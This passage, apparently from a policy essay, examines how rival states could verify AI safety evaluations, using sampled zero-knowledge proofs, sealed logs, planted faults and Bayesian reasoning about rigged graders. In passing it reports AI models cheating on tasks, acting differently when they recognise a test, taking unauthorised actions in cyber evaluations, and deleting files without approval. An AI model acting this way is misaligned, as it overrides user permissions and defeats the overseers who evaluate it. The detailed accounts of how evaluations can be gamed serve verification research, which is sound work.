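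These arrangements have ordinary explanations. A company that shows an outsider its training methods will want to check that the report doesn't reveal them. OpenAI's embedded assessments may give evaluators much better information than before, but they also put the evaluators on the company's premises. Evaluators with deeper access also tend to depend more on the company, because it controls that access.

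None of this shows that an evaluator changed a conclusion to please a company. METR has published unflattering findings, including that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated frequently. But the reader of a favourable report can't easily tell what the evaluator would have written under less pressure. A foreign government would find this even harder, since it does not know the evaluators and could not sue them if they misled it.

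The problem also affects rival evaluators. In the 2025 exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI, OpenAI's staff were able to report the grader's mistakes because they could read the transcripts, and they did so even though the mistakes had made a competitor look worse. If the transcripts had been secret and the companies had been hostile states, Anthropic would have seen only a lower score from a grader its competitor controlled.

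Government evaluators don't depend on a company's goodwill in the same way, but they answer to politicians. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. An evaluator in his government who found a Chinese model safe would contradict official policy. Beijing could therefore suspect CAISI of exaggerating faults in Chinese models and overlooking faults in American ones, and Washington could suspect a Chinese institute of the reverse.

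### What the verification proposals would add

Dong thinks waiting for trust before cooperating is a mistake. Cold War arms control used seismic monitoring, satellites and inspections so that neither side had to rely on the other's good intentions. Dong proposes that third parties run replicable tests before a model is released, covering its ability to write attack code, spread dangerous knowledge and deceive people. After release, tamper-evident records would show which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Since models change quickly and may behave differently when they recognise a test, Dong concludes that verification "must be continuous, independent and jointly designed".

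Shih and colleagues, researchers from China and several Western countries, divide verification into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches, which they regard as complementary. An automated rerun is a form of oversight because it examines what the model does. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 report by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check that a state is following agreed rules. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. One of its example rules is that developers may widely deploy a powerful model only after someone has evaluated its risks.

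These methods could show that an evaluation took place, which model it examined and whether that model is the one in use, but not whether the evaluation was any good. Scher and Thiergart's "evaluations bot", which two countries would build together, is the most direct attempt to solve this problem, but the countries would need to agree on a model that both trusted to do the testing.

| What a rival would ask | What could answer it |
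|---|---|
| Was this the right snapshot? | Hashes, cryptographic proof, monitoring of chips |
| Is the same snapshot in use? | Tamper-evident records, monitoring devices, whistleblowers |
| Did the host discard bad runs? | Sealed logs and random numbers from the inspectors |
| Would the test have found a serious fault? | Planted faults and attackers from both sides |
| Does the behaviour count as a failure? | Criteria agreed in advance, and people from both countries |

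Whistleblowers may be especially useful against a rigged grader. No practical amount of testing can rule out a hidden cue, but whoever trained the grader to respond to it might report it. This works only if staff can report safely to someone outside the company or state, and it offers little protection when very few people know about the cue.

### What a cryptographic proof would show

Dong observes that modern cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing the model's weights. The usual method is a zero-knowledge proof. The host commits to the weights by publishing a hash of them, then runs the model on a test input and produces a short mathematical certificate that the answer came from those weights. Inspectors can check the certificate without seeing the weights.

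For a large model, making such a proof takes far more computation than producing the answer, so inspectors would probably ask for proofs of only a sample. Suppose the host runs 4,100 sessions, finds 41 failures and secretly replaces those transcripts with harmless ones from a safer model. It must publish hashes of all the transcripts before the inspectors choose which ones it has to prove. If they choose 300 at random, they have about a 95% chance of picking at least one of the replacements. Rare failures, which are already the hardest to find, are also the easiest to hide. If the host had replaced only four transcripts, the inspectors would need proofs for more than half of the sessions to have the same chance of picking one.

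Even with a valid proof, the host could cheat in a simpler way. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the host could rerun a failed session with the same snapshot until it went well, and submit only that transcript. The proof would be genuine because the model did produce the transcript. To prevent this, the inspectors have to supply the random numbers for each session after the host has committed to the weights, so that only one transcript per session is valid. If the auditor adapts to the target's replies, it has to use agreed random numbers too.

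Even a complete set of proofs would show only how a particular model behaved on particular tests. If the auditor never created the situation in which the model misbehaves, the proofs would accurately confirm a clean but uninformative result.

### Which results a rival might accept

Inspectors can confirm a reported failure much more easily than a clean result, because they can run the successful attack themselves without trusting the tool that found it. An attack that works only a tenth of the time has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 replays. The inspectors need access to the same snapshot of the model, and both sides have to agree that the behaviour is a failure. They should find it easier to agree about deleting files without permission than about misleading political statements.

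Dong's article gives a small example of the difference. It questions how American institutions certify a model as safe, but it cites, without objection, a UK AI Security Institute report that agents based on Anthropic and OpenAI models took 19 unauthorised actions during cyber evaluations. A government or scholar may find it easy to believe bad news about a competitor's products, as American officials did with DeepSeek. Evidence would be stronger if a state accepted a rival's finding about one of the state's own models.

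Inspectors can also calculate how weak a clean result is. Suppose they think an update has a 20% chance of having introduced a serious fault. The host's tool finds 70% of such faults when it isn't rigged and never raises a false alarm, but the inspectors suspect that the host would rig it to pass a faulty model. If *q* is the chance of rigging, a faulty model passes with probability *q* + 0.3(1 − *q*), and a good model always passes. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a model is faulty despite passing. The inspectors' own tool isn't rigged, but it finds only 40% of faults.

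| Clean result from | Remaining chance of a serious fault |
|---|---|
| Host's tool, no chance of rigging | 7% |
| Host's tool, 50% chance of rigging | 14% |
| Host's tool, 90% chance of rigging | 19% |
| Inspectors' weaker tool | 13% |
| Both tools, 50% chance that the host's is rigged | 9% |

Inspectors who put the chance of rigging above 43% get more reassurance from their own weaker tool than from the host's stronger one. Using both tools is better than using either alone, though the last row assumes that they miss different faults. If they tend to miss the same ones, the remaining chance of a fault is higher. A rival that wanted better evidence might gain more from improving its own tool than from negotiating for a better look at the host's.

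This also suggests how two states could use developer-built tools without fully trusting them. The host would run its best tools on every update and report any serious failure, which the inspectors could reproduce. The inspectors would still run their own tests, because a clean report would not by itself satisfy the agreement. But a host penalized for each failure it reports will be tempted not to report, so the agreement would have to treat a failure the host reports and repairs more leniently than one the inspectors find.

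Sharing a failure is also risky, because the attack that proves it might work on other models, including the inspectors' own. Many of the attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in the Gray Swan contest also worked on other models. Each side may therefore prefer to demonstrate an attack in a secure room rather than send a copy. If an attack makes the model produce instructions for a weapon, the two sides would also have to keep the model's answer secret, perhaps with an information barrier like those designed for warheads.

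Some clean results might still be convincing. Suppose inspectors bring an attack that makes the old snapshot of the coding assistant delete files without approval. The developer retrains the model, and the same attack now fails 30 times in a row. The inspectors know the test can detect the fault because they have seen it do so, and they didn't need the developer's attacker or grader. They should also try variants that the developer hasn't seen, since it may have trained the model to resist only the original wording. If those fail too, the inspectors have good evidence that the developer has fixed this particular fault, though the retraining may have introduced others.
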